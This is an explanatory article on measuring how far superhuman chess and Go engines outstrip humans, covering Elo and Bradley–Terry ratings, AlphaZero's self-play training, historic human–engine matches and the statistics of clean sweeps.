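# Superhuman game-playing programs and the problem of measuring their margin over humans

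## What does a game rating measure?

Engines are computer programs that play chess or Go, and the best of them are stronger than any human player. In chess the turning point came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In Go it came in 2016 and 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one and then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Later programs such as AlphaZero learned both games by playing against themselves. Such engines are usually called superhuman, meaning that they are reliably better than the best humans in even games, which start from the normal position with no advantage to either player.

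Nobody seriously disputes that chess engines are stronger than humans, but there is no agreed figure for the margin between them. Subtracting a human's rating from an engine's gives a number, but a rating only forecasts results among players who have met, either directly or through common opponents. The difference is therefore meaningful only if such games connect the human to the engine.

### Winning, drawing and giving odds

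In chess each side tries to checkmate the other by attacking the enemy king so that no legal move saves it. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), the game is a draw if the player to move has no legal move but is not in check (stalemate), if no series of moves could lead to checkmate, or if the players agree to it. A player can also claim a draw when the same position arises for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A player can finish a knight ahead and still only draw, because a king and knight cannot checkmate a lone king. Draws are common between strong players because a small advantage is often not enough to force checkmate. A win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing.

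Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The player who surrounds more territory wins, whether by one point or fifty. Black moves first, an advantage that players generally put at five to seven points, so White receives compensation points called komi, set at 6.5 under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. Players score only whole points on the board, so the half point in the komi prevents a tie. Draws are possible only in unusual cases, such as under New Zealand rules, where the komi is a whole number.

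A handicap, or odds, is an advantage that the stronger player gives away. In chess, the stronger player usually starts without a pawn, a knight, a rook or even the queen, but can also accept less time on the clock. In Go, the weaker player takes Black and puts extra stones on the board before White's first move, traditionally between two and nine. Amateur Go ranks follow this custom, with one rank worth roughly one stone, so a player four ranks above another gives four stones. In the nineteenth century, people similarly graded chess amateurs by the odds a master had to give them for a fair game, and spoke of a "rook player" much as they would now speak of a 1200 player.

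### The Elo model

The numbers that replaced those labels come from Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. The United States Chess Federation adopted his system in 1960 and FIDE followed in 1970. In its modern form the system is a case of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests between pairs, and *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) sets out the algebra. Leave draws aside for a moment and give every player a positive number, the player's strength. The model assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths:

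P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = strength of A / strength of B

The two probabilities add up to 1, so A's chance of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A player with three times the opponent's strength wins three games in four.

Ratings are these strengths on a logarithmic scale: a rating is some constant plus 400 × log10(strength). When one rating is subtracted from another the constant drops out, and the difference D is 400 times the logarithm of the strength ratio. The ratio itself is therefore 10^(D/400). Putting that back into A's chance of winning gives the Elo formula:

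expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is A's rating minus B's, and the expected score is the average number of points A should make per game, counting a draw as half a point.

| Rating difference D | Expected score of the stronger player | Points for the weaker player in 1,000 games | Score in FIDE's official table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 360 | 64% |
| 200 | 76.0% | 240 | 76% |
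| 400 | 90.9% | 91 | 92% |
| 800 | 99.0% | 10 | 100% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1 | 100% |

The last column comes from the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), which use a printed table instead of the formula. The table is based on Elo's version of the model, in which a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. The choice of curve hardly matters for most purposes. At a difference of 160 points, the stronger player's expected score is 71.4% under Elo's curve and 71.5% under the formula. But the two differ greatly when the rating gap is very large. At 1,200 points, the weaker player's expected score is one point in 1,000 games under the formula and about one point in 90,000 under the normal curve. It would take thousands of games between players that far apart to find out which is more accurate.

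Only the difference D enters the formula, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE describes its scale as "an arbitrary one". *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) writes the FIDE ratings of 1995 to 2007 as 1500 plus a multiple of each player's Bradley–Terry parameter, but any other number would have worked as well as 1500. Nobody can work out how well a player plays from a rating of 2800 without also knowing somebody else's rating on the same scale.

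The model also assumes that strength ratios multiply. If A is a 3-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 3-to-1 favourite against C, then A must be a 9-to-1 favourite against C. But among real players, sometimes A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C. No set of ratings can reproduce this pattern, which is called intransitivity.

An expected score doesn't determine how often a player wins, because a draw counts as half a win. A score of 0.75 could mean 75 wins and 25 losses in 100 games, or 50 wins and 50 draws. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) points to "a logical void" in the rating system, which accepts draws but has no model of how likely they are. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* makes the chance of a draw in chess depend on the two players' average rating as well as on the difference between their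 ratings. If that is right, two pairs of players with the same rating difference D could reach the same expected score through quite different mixtures of wins and draws. The problem hardly arises in Go, where the expected score is the chance of winning.

### One update by hand

Ratings change with results. The basic rule, as Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe it, is zero-sum: the winner gains points in proportion to the probability that he or she would have lost, and the loser drops by the same amount. With draws included, it reads:

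new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K scales each change in a player's rating. For most adults, FIDE sets K at 40 for the first 30 games, then 20, then 10 once the player's rating has reached 2400.

When a player rated 1800 plays one rated 2000, the weaker player's expected score is 0.24. If K is 20 for both and the weaker player wins, the result exceeds the forecast by 0.76, so 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points move from the stronger player to the weaker one. The ratings become 1815.2 and 1984.8. A draw would have moved 5.2 points in the same direction, and a win for the stronger player would have moved 4.8 points the other way. If the pair play 100 decisive games at the predicted rate and, for simplicity, every change is calculated from the original ratings, the weaker player gains 364.8 points from 24 wins and loses 364.8 points from 76 losses. Ratings that forecast correctly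 therefore stay the same on average, which is all the procedure is designed to achieve.

When two players' ratings are very far apart, the stronger player's wins add little or nothing to their rating. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* gives the example of a grandmaster rated 2650 playing an opponent rated 1900. FIDE's table gives the grandmaster an expected score of 100%, so the grandmaster loses 5 points for a draw and 10 for a loss, and gains nothing for a win. For players below 2650, FIDE still counts any difference above 400 points as exactly 400. Under this rule, a player with a K of 10 gains 0.8 points for each win whether the opponent is 400 points weaker or 1,000, so those points carry no information about the gap.

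### Performance ratings, pools and anchors

A performance rating is the rating that would have predicted a player's score in a particular set of games. A player who scores 7½ out of 10 against opponents who average 2000 has a performance rating of 2193, because a score of 75% corresponds to a lead of 193 points in FIDE's table. A score of 9 out of 10 gives 2366, and 9½ gives 2470. For 10 out of 10 there is no such rating, because no finite rating difference gives an expected score of 100% in the Elo formula. The FIDE regulations call the difference "necessarily indeterminate" and set it at 800 by convention, so the resulting 2800 is a placeholder rather than an estimate.

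All of these figures depend on the opponents' ratings, which belong to a rating pool, a group of players whose ratings come only from games among themselves. In a hypothetical example, two chess clubs, Harbour and Hill, never play each other. Both start every member at 1500 and update the ratings after games. Harbour's members are casual players and Hill's are tournament veterans, but after a few years the best player at each club is rated 1700. Within either club the ratings are accurate, and the 1700 player scores about 76% against a clubmate rated 1500. The ratings can't be used to compare players from different clubs, because the recorded results would be the same whether the real gap between the two best players was zero or 800 points.

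Then Mira, rated 1600 at Harbour, joins Hill, where her rating settles at 1300 after a season. If she plays as well as before, Harbour rates players of the same strength 300 points higher than Hill does. Harbour's champion would be rated 1400 at Hill and could expect to score about 15% against Hill's champion. Mira is the anchor, the player (or set of games) that links one pool's ratings to another scale.

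The whole comparison now depends on her. If she had a poor season and her true level at Hill is 1400, the correction is only 200 points and the Harbour champion's expected score rises to 24%. A second traveller would help if both travellers' ratings changed by about the same amount. If the second one's rating fell by 450 points, no single correction would fit both, and the clubs would differ in more than where their scales start. Hill's secretary might also declare the club champion a 2000 player and shift everybody else to match. That would set Hill's scale, but nobody would learn anything about Harbour from it. Engines and people are like the two clubs, since engines mostly play other engines and people mostly play other people.

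Ratings also depend on the time control, which is the thinking time each player is allowed. For its standard ratings, FIDE requires at least 120 minutes per player, based on a 60-move game, when either player is rated 2400 or higher. Blitz games allow ten minutes or less. A time control written as 3'+2" gives each player three minutes plus two seconds a move. A rating gap at one time control may not hold at another, especially between a person and a machine.

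### Three meanings of "how much better"

Even with a single pool and unlimited games, "how much better is the engine?" would run three separate questions together.

When people ask how much stronger an engine is than the best humans, they often mean what its expected score would be against them in even games at a stated time control. Elo points measure only this expected score. They work well while both sides score something, but they fail as the score approaches 100%.

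Another way to measure the margin is by the largest handicap the engine could give and still make an even score. The handicap can be in pawns and knights, in Go stones, or in minutes on the clock. Handicaps are useful because the stronger side can keep giving more until the games become close again. But their value in Elo points varies with the strength of the players. A missing knight is worth far fewer Elo points between beginners, who lose knights by accident anyway, than between masters.

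Players can also be compared with perfect play instead of with each other. Perfect play never worsens the result that best play by both sides would give. The margin is then the difference between how often the best human makes a move that worsens this result and how often the engine does. Measuring it doesn't require a match between them, but it requires knowing the correct result in each position, and for most positions nobody knows it.

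Two players can be equal in one of these three quantities and differ in another. For example, two humans might play a flawless engine, one holding the balance for 50 moves before making a losing mistake and the other for only 15. Both lose every game, so their expected scores are identical, but the first plays far closer to perfection and would probably need a smaller handicap. Perfect play also doesn't guarantee good results when the engine gives a handicap. If the engine starts without a rook and the position is lost against best replies, no move can worsen the result, so every legal move is perfect by the definition, including the ones that lose at once. To win such games, an engine must find moves that a fallible opponent is likely to answer badly, an ability the definition leaves out.

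## How does self-play carry a program past the best humans?

AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learns by self-play, which means it trains only on games against itself. DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with nearly identical settings, and gave them the rules but no human games. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned Go in much the same way a few months earlier.

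Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess engines relied on human knowledge. Stockfish, the leading one, judged positions by features its developers had chosen, such as extra pieces or a safe king, and whose weights they had tuned. It combined this with alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through a huge number of moves and skips any line that provably can't affect the choice. AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of the handwritten knowledge and searches more selectively.

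### The network and the search

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a number v between −1 and +1. The number v predicts the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

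The network could play on its own by always choosing its most probable move. AlphaZero instead uses it to guide a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The search consists of many short runs called simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N_parent / (1 + N)

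P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. N_parent is the number of times the search has visited the position the move is played from. Q is the average value, for the player making the move, of the positions the search has reached through it. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the rule in this form for the Go engine KataGo and sets c at 1.1.

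The second term is a bonus for moves that are probable but little explored. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually tries even improbable moves. After enough visits, the choice of move depends mainly on Q.

When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it once. If the game has ended, the program uses the game's result as the value instead. It then updates Q and N for every move along the path and starts the next simulation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during training. Each move's search probability, π, is its share of the visits. In training games the program picks its move at random according to these probabilities to vary its play, while in matches it plays the move with the most visits. In training it also mixes random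 noise into P at the start of each search, so that it sometimes explores moves the network rates very low.

At the end of a game, every position in it has two training targets: the search probabilities π and the final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1 for the player who was to move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, adjust the parameters θ to reduce this loss:

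loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second term, summed over all legal moves, is smallest when the network's move probabilities p equal the search probabilities. The third term is a small penalty on large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance features of particular games. The updated network then plays the next games.

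### One cycle with numbers

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C, in an invented position. The network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and predicts a result of v = 0.10, slightly better than a draw. Set c to 1, leave out the noise, count Q as 0 for a move the search has not tried, and count the network's first look at the position as one visit. The first four simulations might go like this:

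| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | +0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.50 |

Move A looks fine at first, but the second simulation goes one move deeper and finds a reply that wins a knight, so A's average value drops to −0.20. A's score in the third row is therefore −0.20 + 0.60 × √3 / 3, or 0.15, and the search turns to B.

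After 800 simulations, A might have 24 visits with an average value of −0.22, B 768 visits with an average of 0.45, and C 8 visits with an average of 0.15. The search probabilities are then 0.03, 0.96 and 0.01. White plays B and, say, goes on to win, so z is +1.

For this position the squared error is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81. The move term, using natural logarithms, is 1.19, because the network gave only 0.30 to a move that the search gave 0.96. The loss without the penalty is 2.00. If training changes the network's probabilities to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and its predicted result to 0.20, the loss falls to 1.45. (A real training step changes the outputs for any one position much less, and works on thousands of positions at once.) The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with equal probabilities for A and B. It needs fewer simulations to establish that A loses a knight, which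 leaves more for the moves after B.

The result of one game is weak evidence about any position in it, since White might have won only because Black blundered 20 moves later. The network's prediction becomes useful because training fits it to the results of millions of games.

### Why each round can improve on the last

The search makes a mediocre network play better by checking its initial evaluation of a position against what happens a few moves later. Averaging the evaluations also cancels some of the network's errors, and where a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules give the exact value.

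In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search adds to AlphaGo Zero's strength. In a tournament among Go programs at five seconds a move, the network alone was rated 3,055 Elo and the full program 5,185. Under the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Nobody can check that directly, and the figure depends on the programs of intermediate strength that link their ratings. By the end of training, though, the network without any lookahead was almost level with AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

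Training lets the network predict, without searching, part of what the search found, and the next search starts from those predictions. The process stalls if the search is too short. Wu explains that with few simulations, the visit counts hardly differ from the network's original probabilities, so the network has little to learn from them. But longer searches mean fewer games, and each game gives only one result to learn from. To balance these, KataGo searched fully on a quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched positions.

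The opponent also improves at the same rate as the program, because in self-play both sides use the same network. Games therefore stay competitive from the first random moves to the last day of training. A beginner who played only against a world champion would lose every game, and the results would contain almost no information about which moves were better.

Self-play does not guarantee that a program will keep getting stronger. To guard against decline, AlphaGo Zero replaced its old network only when the new one won at least 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network, apparently without harm. A self-play program also trains only on positions that its own games reach, which can leave it weak in others.

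A program that learns to copy experts may be limited by the human games it learns from. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this with a second network of the same design, trained to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play network did and was stronger at first, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. This is good evidence that self-play had gone beyond the best human level in Go, although it is indirect because AlphaGo Zero's opponent was another program.

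### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's training was short but used a lot of hardware. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). The chess version played 44 million games in nine hours and went through 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each. In test games at one second a move, it overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training.

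The 2017 preprint reports a match of 100 chess games against the Stockfish version that had won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines, in 2016. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It won 25 of its 50 games with White but only 3 with Black. A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to an Elo difference of:

400 × log10(0.64 / 0.36) = 100 points

Stockfish's defenders objected to the conditions. Both programs had exactly one minute for every move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending more time on critical positions. It ran on 64 processor threads, a setup that had been tested little, and had only one gigabyte of hash memory, where an engine stores positions it has already analysed. Tord Romstad, one of its developers, also pointed out that the version was a year old, and he expected many more draws under normal conditions. Others complained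 that AlphaZero ran on four TPUs while Stockfish had only ordinary processors.

DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published the result in the journal *Science* that December. Stockfish had 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Over 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. That is 574.5 points, or 57.45%:

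400 × log10(0.5745 / 0.4255) = 52 points

The measured lead was about half what it had been in the first match. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop. If the games were independent, sampling error gives a range of roughly 70 to 130 points for the first match and 45 to 60 for the second. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. But both programs also had more time per move, so the matches don't show how much of the change came from the better Stockfish settings.

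AlphaZero still beat Stockfish in the longer match, which dealt with the critics' complaints about memory, cores and time, according to the chess news site chess24. It also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018, and won further matches that began from common human openings and from the openings used in the TCEC championship. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In another match, Stockfish had a strong opening book, a store of prepared first moves. According to Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, the book helped Stockfish win a substantial number of games as White, but not the match. DeepMind attributes some of AlphaZero's losses to the random variation in its opening moves, which it needed to avoid repeating the same games.

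There is no clear answer to whether either program had a hardware advantage in the 2018 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero is designed for them, so each program ran on the hardware it was built for. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero used far more computation to evaluate each position.

Draws also make the lead look small. AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner, and the same record in a match with no draws would put it about 565 points ahead. Silver and colleagues mention that frequent draws between strong chess players compress the Elo scale compared with Go or shogi, so a 52-point lead in chess can't be assumed to reflect the same difference in skill as a 52-point lead in Go.

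### More computing, more strength

Researchers have used smaller games to study how much extra computing improves a program trained by self-play, because training hundreds of versions for chess or Go would be too expensive.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex, in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played them against each other. Another program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards this small, and Jones set perfect play at zero on his Elo scale. Between random and perfect play, the best programs gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The compute needed for perfect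 play grew sevenfold with each increase in board size.

Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. He varied the search from one position to 512, and larger searches made the same network stronger. A program with ten times as much training could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago, a game of five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They connect the results to the Bradley–Terry strengths behind Elo ratings. If ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength is proportional to compute raised to some power α. The expected score of program A against program B then depends only on the ratio of their computes:

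expected score of A = 1 / (1 + (compute of B / compute of A)^α)

The same formula works if you replace compute with the number of network parameters and use a different α. The table shows the effect of doubling, calculated from the published results.

| Study | Game | What doubles | α | Elo points gained | Expected score against the smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | Training compute | about 1.3 | about 150 | about 70% |
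| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 66 | 59% |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four | Network parameters | 0.88 | 106 | 65% |
| Neumann and Gros | Pentago | Network parameters | 0.87 | 105 | 65% |

Jones describes his result as a program with twice the compute winning about two games in three. He compares this to a toy game in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning. The match is only approximate, because a two-thirds chance corresponds to an α of 1 rather than the value Jones found in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why their α for compute is less than half of the one in Hex. The games differ, and Jones increased both the depth and width of his networks, while Neumann and Gros increased only the width.

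These exponents differ too much across the three small games to predict ratings in chess or Go. The straight lines also level off in Connect Four, where the largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly and adding more parameters made no further difference. If the same relation between network size and compute held for full-sized games, AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero would have been stronger with networks up to a hundred times larger and the same training compute, though Neumann and Gros warn that both the games and the type of network are different.

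Larger networks don't always play better, either. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained programs for checkers and Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware programs hadn't reached perfect play when this happened, since different training settings produced stronger ones. In both games, many different sequences of moves lead to a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in the training games. The largest networks predicted results more accurately from these late positions but less accurately from early positions, which matter more.

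### The engines that followed

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published the method, and others built on it. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took about 74 GPU-years to train (years of computing on one graphics processor), spread over 2,000 GPUs. KataGo, an open-source Go engine begun by David Wu, surpassed it with 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth as much. KataGo varies the length of its searches, and it also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board and what the final score will be. If a game is lost because of one corner, these extra targets show where the network's predictions were wrong, whereas the result alone does not.

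KataGo's training continued long after its first paper. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days and calls KataGo the strongest publicly available Go program of the time.

In chess, volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on AlphaZero's principles, and for some years it was about as strong as Stockfish. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, fast enough to run on ordinary processors, and kept the alpha-beta search. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, had predicted after the AlphaZero match that the strongest engine would probably combine the two. Stockfish has since pulled ahead of Leela. Self-play with AlphaZero's kind of search can produce a superhuman chess engine, but no longer the strongest one.

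### Training without a human comparison

Training an engine like AlphaZero or KataGo never requires a human opponent. The search provides the target for the move probabilities, and the rules determine the result of each game. If every grandmaster were 500 rating points weaker, AlphaZero's training and its matches against Stockfish would have gone the same way. The training loss doesn't measure the engine's margin over humans either, because it compares the network only with its own searches and games.

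Silver and colleagues published a chart of AlphaZero's Elo rating during training. They calculated the ratings from games between successive versions of AlphaZero and Stockfish, played at one second per move, and set the scale by assigning Stockfish its publicly listed rating. To interpret AlphaZero's rating as a lead over the human world champion, a reader has to know where Stockfish's rating came from and whether any humans played in the games used to calculate it.

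## Why can even games no longer measure the margin?

The best humans and the best engines have played few serious even games, and none for years. The last big chess match was in 2006, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017. The chess matches stopped while humans were still scoring points, so their results apply to engines much weaker than today's. The Go matches continued until the humans scored nothing, which shows only that the margin exceeds some minimum.

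### The chess matches, 1997 to 2006

Kasparov won his first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by 4–2. IBM then improved the machine, and it won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and the other three were draws. Under the Elo formula, a score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points. But later analysis showed that Kasparov had resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3 and the estimated lead would have been zero. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) warns that the win does not imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

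Humans and engines stayed roughly level for several years. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. The time control could decide who came out ahead. In 1998 Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4½–1½ to the program Rebel 10 over six fast games but won 1½–½ over two games at tournament speed. Harding's *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?* explains that speed favours the machine because time trouble and short-range blunders are more likely to decide a fast game.

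In June 2005 Michael Adams, the world number seven, lost 5½–½ to Hydra, a chess machine with 32 processors. ChessBase's *Michael Adams mauled by a machine* reports that his only draw came from a blocked position that Hydra evaluated as winning. The score corresponds to a lead of 417 Elo points and a performance rating of about 3150.

ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) collected reactions from experts, two of whom doubted that the score could show how strong Hydra was. The statistician Jeff Sonas pointed out that 55 points out of 60 would give the same performance rating as 5½ out of 6, though it would be far more impressive. His own method, which accounts for the number of games, rated the performance at about 2850. The chess writer Mig Greengard complained that after such a one-sided match nobody knew how strong Hydra was. It had not needed any extraordinary moves, and he would have found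 a narrow win over a well-prepared Adams more convincing. Adams had prepared much less than Kasparov and Kramnik had for their matches and had no copy of Hydra to practise against, so the score does not reflect the players' strength alone.

The last known human win against a leading engine at tournament speed came on 21 November 2005, in a team match in Bilbao. *Bilbao* (Levy 2005) describes how Ruslan Ponomariov, a former FIDE world champion, was winning against Fritz when he pushed a pawn two squares. He had forgotten the en passant rule, which allowed Fritz to capture the pawn as if it had moved only one. His position collapsed, but Fritz then played a bishop move that looked winning but lost, because the refutation was too deep for its search to find. The engines still won the event 8–4, with five wins, six draws and this one loss. In *8:4 final score for the machines* (Levy 2005), the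 arbiter saw little point in anyone outside the world's top ten playing a leading program again.

Kramnik tried again in Bonn in 2006 and lost 4–2, with four draws and two losses, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). ChessBase's *Man vs machine shocker* (2006) reports that he lost the second game from a drawn position by overlooking a checkmate in one move, with half an hour left on his clock. A score of 4–2 corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. Had he drawn that game and the others ended the same way, the lead would have been 58. But the last game might have ended differently, because Kramnik entered it a point behind and, as Shahade (2006) notes in *Fritz Wins Match 4:2*, had to win.

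*Historical riddle* (Müller, 2020) calls Bonn the last big match between a human and a machine, so elite matches ended before programs were winning every game of long matches. The most recent serious even match put the program, running on an ordinary two-processor computer, 120 rating points ahead. No comparable match exists for AlphaZero or any modern version of Stockfish.

### The Go matches, 2015 to 2017

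AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. They also played five informal games at a faster speed, and Fan won two. These results are consistent, since a player who wins 80% of games will win five in a row about one time in three. After DeepMind announced the match, Lee Sedol thought he could give the program one or two handicap stones. In March 2016 he lost 4–1 to a stronger version. He won the fourth game with an unexpected 78th move, and DeepMind later corrected the weakness that move had exposed.

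On 29 December 2016 a new version, AlphaGo Master, began playing professionals on a Go server under an anonymous account. By 4 January, when DeepMind confirmed what it was, Master had won 60 games and lost none. Its opponents included many world champions, among them Ke Jie, who lost three times. In all but one of the 60 games, the players had only 20 or 30 seconds a move in overtime. Master then beat Ke Jie 3–0 in a formal match in May 2017.

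The table converts each score into the rating lead that fits it best.

| Match | Year | Engine's score | Best-fitting lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov | 1997 | 3½ out of 6 | 58 |
| Hydra–Adams | 2005 | 5½ out of 6 | 417 |
| Bilbao team match | 2005 | 8 out of 12 | 120 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik | 2006 | 4 out of 6 | 120 |
| AlphaGo–Fan Hui, formal games | 2015 | 5 out of 5 | infinite |
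| AlphaGo–Lee Sedol | 2016 | 4 out of 5 | 241 |
| AlphaGo Master online | 2016–17 | 60 out of 60 | infinite |
| AlphaGo Master–Ke Jie | 2017 | 3 out of 3 | infinite |

### What 60–0 proves

Suppose Master had the same probability p of winning each of its 60 online games, independently of the others. The probability of winning all 60 is then p^60, which is largest when p is 1. No finite rating lead gives a p of 1, so the best-fitting lead is infinite. The same is true for any clean sweep, whether it lasts three games or 3,000.

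It is more useful to ask which leads are too small to be plausible. If p were 0.90, for example, Master would win 60 games in a row only about twice in 1,000 attempts. Statisticians commonly draw the line at one attempt in 20, which gives 95% confidence:

p^60 = 0.05

p = 0.05^(1/60) = 0.9513

lead = 400 × log10(0.9513 / 0.0487) = 516 points

So Master's win rate was at least 95.1% and its lead at least 516 points. The 60–0 score sets no upper limit on the lead, because any larger lead would make that score more likely. For several true leads, the next table gives the probability of a 60–0 score, how often the human would win a game, and how many straight wins the engine would need to prove a lead of that size by the same method.

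| True lead | Chance of 60–0 | Games per human win | Straight wins needed as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.3% | 11 | 32 |
| 516 | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| 800 | 55% | 101 | about 300 |
| 1,200 | 94% | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1,500 | 99% | about 5,600 | about 17,000 |
| 2,000 | 99.9% | about 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A lead of 400 rating points is hard to believe after a 60–0 result. But leads of 1,200 and 2,000 points would both make that result almost certain, so the games hardly help us tell which is correct.

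If all the ratings are on one scale, a human rated 2800 would need a long match to reliably tell an engine rated 3300 from one rated 4300. An answer on the question site Chess Stack Exchange claims that the human would find no difference, which is close to true for a short match. Leaving draws aside, the human would win about one game in 19 against the weaker engine and one in 5,600 against the stronger. The weaker engine would win all six games of a short match 72% of the time, so a 6–0 result would hardly distinguish the two. But it would win 60 games in a row only 4% of the time, compared with 99% for the stronger engine. Distinguishing the stronger engine from one rated 5300 would take a far longer match.

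Adding an assumption makes it possible to get a finite estimate from a sweep. One standard method adds an imaginary win and an imaginary loss to the record, which turns 60–0 into 61–1 and gives a lead of 714 points. Another adds half a win and half a loss, and gives 833. The 119-point difference comes entirely from the choice of method. FIDE's 800-point convention gives the same lead for 3–0 as for 60–0.

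The 516-point minimum also applies to the average of Master's opponents in fast online games, not to the best human at a slow time control. Ke Jie lost six games to Master, three online and three in the formal match. Even if the difference in time controls is ignored, six straight wins prove a lead of only about 75 points over him. The 3–0 result of the formal match does not by itself rule out that Ke Jie was the stronger player, since Master would win three in a row about one time in 20 with only a 37% chance in each game. Nobody believes that he was stronger, but that judgment rests on the other games.

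### Seventeen thousand wins in a row

If an engine's true lead is 1,500 points, the human's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(1500/400)) = 1 / 5,624

The engine would need n straight wins to prove this lead, where n solves:

(1 − 1/5,624)^n = 0.05

The number of wins needed is about 16,850. As a rule of thumb, it is three times the number of games in which the human would be expected to win once. Every additional 400 points of lead multiplies the number of wins needed by ten.

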